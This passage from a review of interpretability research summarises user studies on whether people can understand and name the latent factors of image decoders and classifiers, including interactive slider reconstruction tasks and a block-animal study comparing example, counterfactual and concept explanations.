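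Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite one study with medical experts, by Carrie Cai and colleagues in 2019. Pathologists worked faster with a tool that let them turn a concept up or down than with examples alone, and the tool helped them think more systematically about the features that matter for a diagnosis. But according to Ross and colleagues, its sliders retrieved existing pictures for concepts that users had defined. The result supports sliders for named concepts and doesn't show that a pathologist could work out what an unnamed factor means.

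### Setting the factors to reproduce a picture

Ross and colleagues' main test makes people use the factors. The participant sees a decoded picture, a target picture from the same decoder and a control for each factor, usually a slider. The task is to adjust the controls until the pictures match. For black-and-white pictures whose shapes cover the pixels $A$ and $B$, the match is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

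Two digits of 40 pixels each that share 30 pixels cover 50 in total, so they match by 60%. Participants had to reach a 75% match for handwritten digits and 90% for the other data, but could skip a target after trying for 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who knows that the third slider controls the slant can set it immediately instead of trying the sliders one by one and watching the percentage.

Each row of the table gives averages for 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and all the decoders have five factors. DCI is a disentanglement score that reaches 1 when each latent factor helps predict only one true factor. InfoGAN is a GAN trained to make its factors recognisable in its pictures, and β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between factors.

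| Data | Decoder | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
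| | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

On the artificial data, people did better with the more disentangled decoders, so the scores partly reflect how well people understand the factors. But the two VAEs have the same DCI, and people found the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the plain autoencoder and the curves VAE nearly as easy as the true factors. Comments from the students suggest this is because the curves VAE had separate factors for slope and height, while two factors of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees produces such mixtures, and the student who saw them found them confusing.

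For digits, an ordinary VAE helped people hardly more than a plain autoencoder. This is a concern for the explainers trained by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which are also VAEs. The result may slightly understate how well people would understand those explainers, because their training includes the causal term and a viewer mainly needs to understand the causal factors. It still suggests that people may not be able to read the noncausal factors as "slant" or "thickness".

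The best decoder for digits used labels to put the digit's identity in its own factor, so participants could choose the digit first and then adjust its style. Its advantage over the plain autoencoder was large. The study ran 435 statistical tests, so the corrected significance threshold was $p < 0.00011$. The difference in how far participants were from the target while adjusting the sliders met this threshold, but the difference in targets matched did not ($p = 0.0006$).

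More factors probably make a bad code much harder to use. When the number of factors doubled to ten, the share of matched targets fell only from 38% to 35% for the plain autoencoder and from 73% to 71% for the decoder with labels. But Ross and colleagues left out everyone who matched none of the seven digits. With ten factors, this removed 58% of the people who used the autoencoder and 12% of those who used the decoder with labels. Counting them as zeros would lower the ten-factor results to about 15% and 62%.

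People can also match a target without understanding the factors, by moving one slider at a time and keeping whatever raises the percentage. This works better when the decoder can draw only a narrow range of pictures, so it may have helped the β-TCVAE, which reproduced digits least accurately of the models whose errors Ross and colleagues report. Ross and colleagues answer that the version with labels has a wider range and still did better, and that the true factors of the curves have no reconstruction error and did best. Participants tended to improve from question to question with the true factors and with the labelled version, which suggests that they were learning what the sliders do.

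Ten other students talked through the digits task and could write a name beside each slider. On average, only 20% of them could name a factor of the plain autoencoder, but all of them named at least one factor of each of the β-TCVAEs. They didn't always agree on the names. With labels for the digits, five students who used the five-factor version called one style factor "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all describe turning or slant. Without labels, the names for one factor were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Each of these could accurately describe what a student saw, because the factor's effect may depend on the digit on the screen.

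One student compared the sliders to a game where you know what you mean but have no agreed word for it. A person can evidently learn to use a factor without being able to name it, but that isn't quite enough for someone who has to write down why a classifier rejected a picture.

### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people which attributes a classifier uses, whereas Ross and colleagues' task has no classifier. The pictures show two kinds of animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies blue, so colour helps to tell them apart. Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks, but only where the legs already show the class. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

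A program draws the animals, so Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the trained classifier's predictions. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, the block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%. Background changes flipped predictions in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted the background as irrelevant.

They recruited 240 people with academic degrees, trained them with three short videos and kept 192 after checking their written answers. Each person saw one of three displays and marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant:

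- The example display showed 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score.
- The counterfactual display showed rows of generated pictures in which the score gradually changes.
- The concept display showed five directions found by factorising the classifier's activations, much as in ICE, through example pictures with highlighted regions.

The counterfactuals come from the classifier itself, which is an invertible network. It turns a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score as $w^T z + b$. The altered picture is

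$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w),$$

and its score is higher by $\alpha\, w^T w$. Since the inverse is exact, the decoder loses no detail, unlike a VAE. But each row follows the same direction $w$ and changes legs, colour and block shape together, like Singla and colleagues' single dial. The study is therefore a test of decoded counterfactuals, and only indirectly of separate factors.

| Display | People | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
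|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the examples. They did help with colour, the hardest cue to find. Among the example pictures there are blue Stretchies and red Peekies, and many people concluded from these exceptions that colour couldn't matter. The counterfactuals change the colour of the same animal as the score changes, so this mistake is harder to make. (Sixt and colleagues hadn't planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, so the gain for colour needs another study to confirm it.)

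The counterfactuals did worse on the background because they changed it very slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured the change with a separate network trained on pictures without biases, and found an average of 0.045 for the background, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for the legs. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 29 reported no change in the background and 21 noticed one. Twelve of those 21 took it as a sign that the background mattered. So a network can detect a change that many people miss, and people who notice a side effect of the decoder may attribute it to the classifier.

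This also helps reconcile the study with the good results for StylEx. People can ignore a faint change when they only have to describe the most prominent one, but not when they have to judge the background. Faces also have familiar attributes that people already have words for, while the block animals were new to everyone.

Participants did very badly with the concept display. Marking everything as relevant would have given 60% correct answers, and marking everything as irrelevant 40%. Participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but a highlighted animal could indicate its colour, its shape or its posture. This mismatch explains why they missed relevant attributes better than it explains why about four in five thought the background was relevant. The five directions also correlated only weakly with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34), so the poor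 results may be partly due to the concepts rather than to how people read them.

Plain examples are evidently hard to improve on as explanations. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, explanations with labelled concepts also helped people guess the network's prediction only slightly more than example pictures did. StylEx's user study showed that its attributes are clearer than another set of GAN coordinates, but it did not test whether people learn more about a classifier from them than from a sorted page of photographs.

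No participant in the studies of StylEx, interactive reconstruction or the block animals had to predict the classifier's output for a new picture. Sixt and colleagues avoided this task because participants in an earlier study of saliency maps had found it very hard. The task would also need carefully chosen pictures, because anyone can predict that a good classifier will label an obvious 3 as a 3, even without an explanation. An animal with ambiguous legs and a bright red body would be a better test, because a correct prediction requires knowing that the classifier uses colour.

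People who notice a classifier's bias may still accept it. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Names written by a model

A vision-language model could look at a factor sweep and name the factor so the viewer would not have to, but the checks on such names described so far are limited. For handwritten digits, one can compare CLIP's name with the known digit, which is how the wrong name "makefile" was found. Gu and colleagues tested whether a language model could use their text descriptions to predict a feature's activity. Neither test shows whether people would choose the same name, or whether changing the factor changes the thing named.

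The students' labels for the digits show that a single name can leave out part of what a factor changes. A model might label the disputed factor "thickness", and nobody would learn that the same slider also seems to turn a 0 into a 1. Having the model name each factor from several different sets of pictures would reveal some of these cases.

Interactive reconstruction could provide a stricter check. All participants would get sliders, labeled with the generated names for one group, with the same names shuffled for another, and with no names for a third. If the correct names didn't help people match more targets, they would be of little use as explanations.

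One can also check a factor's name by varying the factor and measuring several attributes with a separate network, as Sixt and colleagues did for the background. This can reveal that a factor called "sleeve length" also darkens the garment, but only if someone thinks to measure darkness and has labels for training the network to do so.
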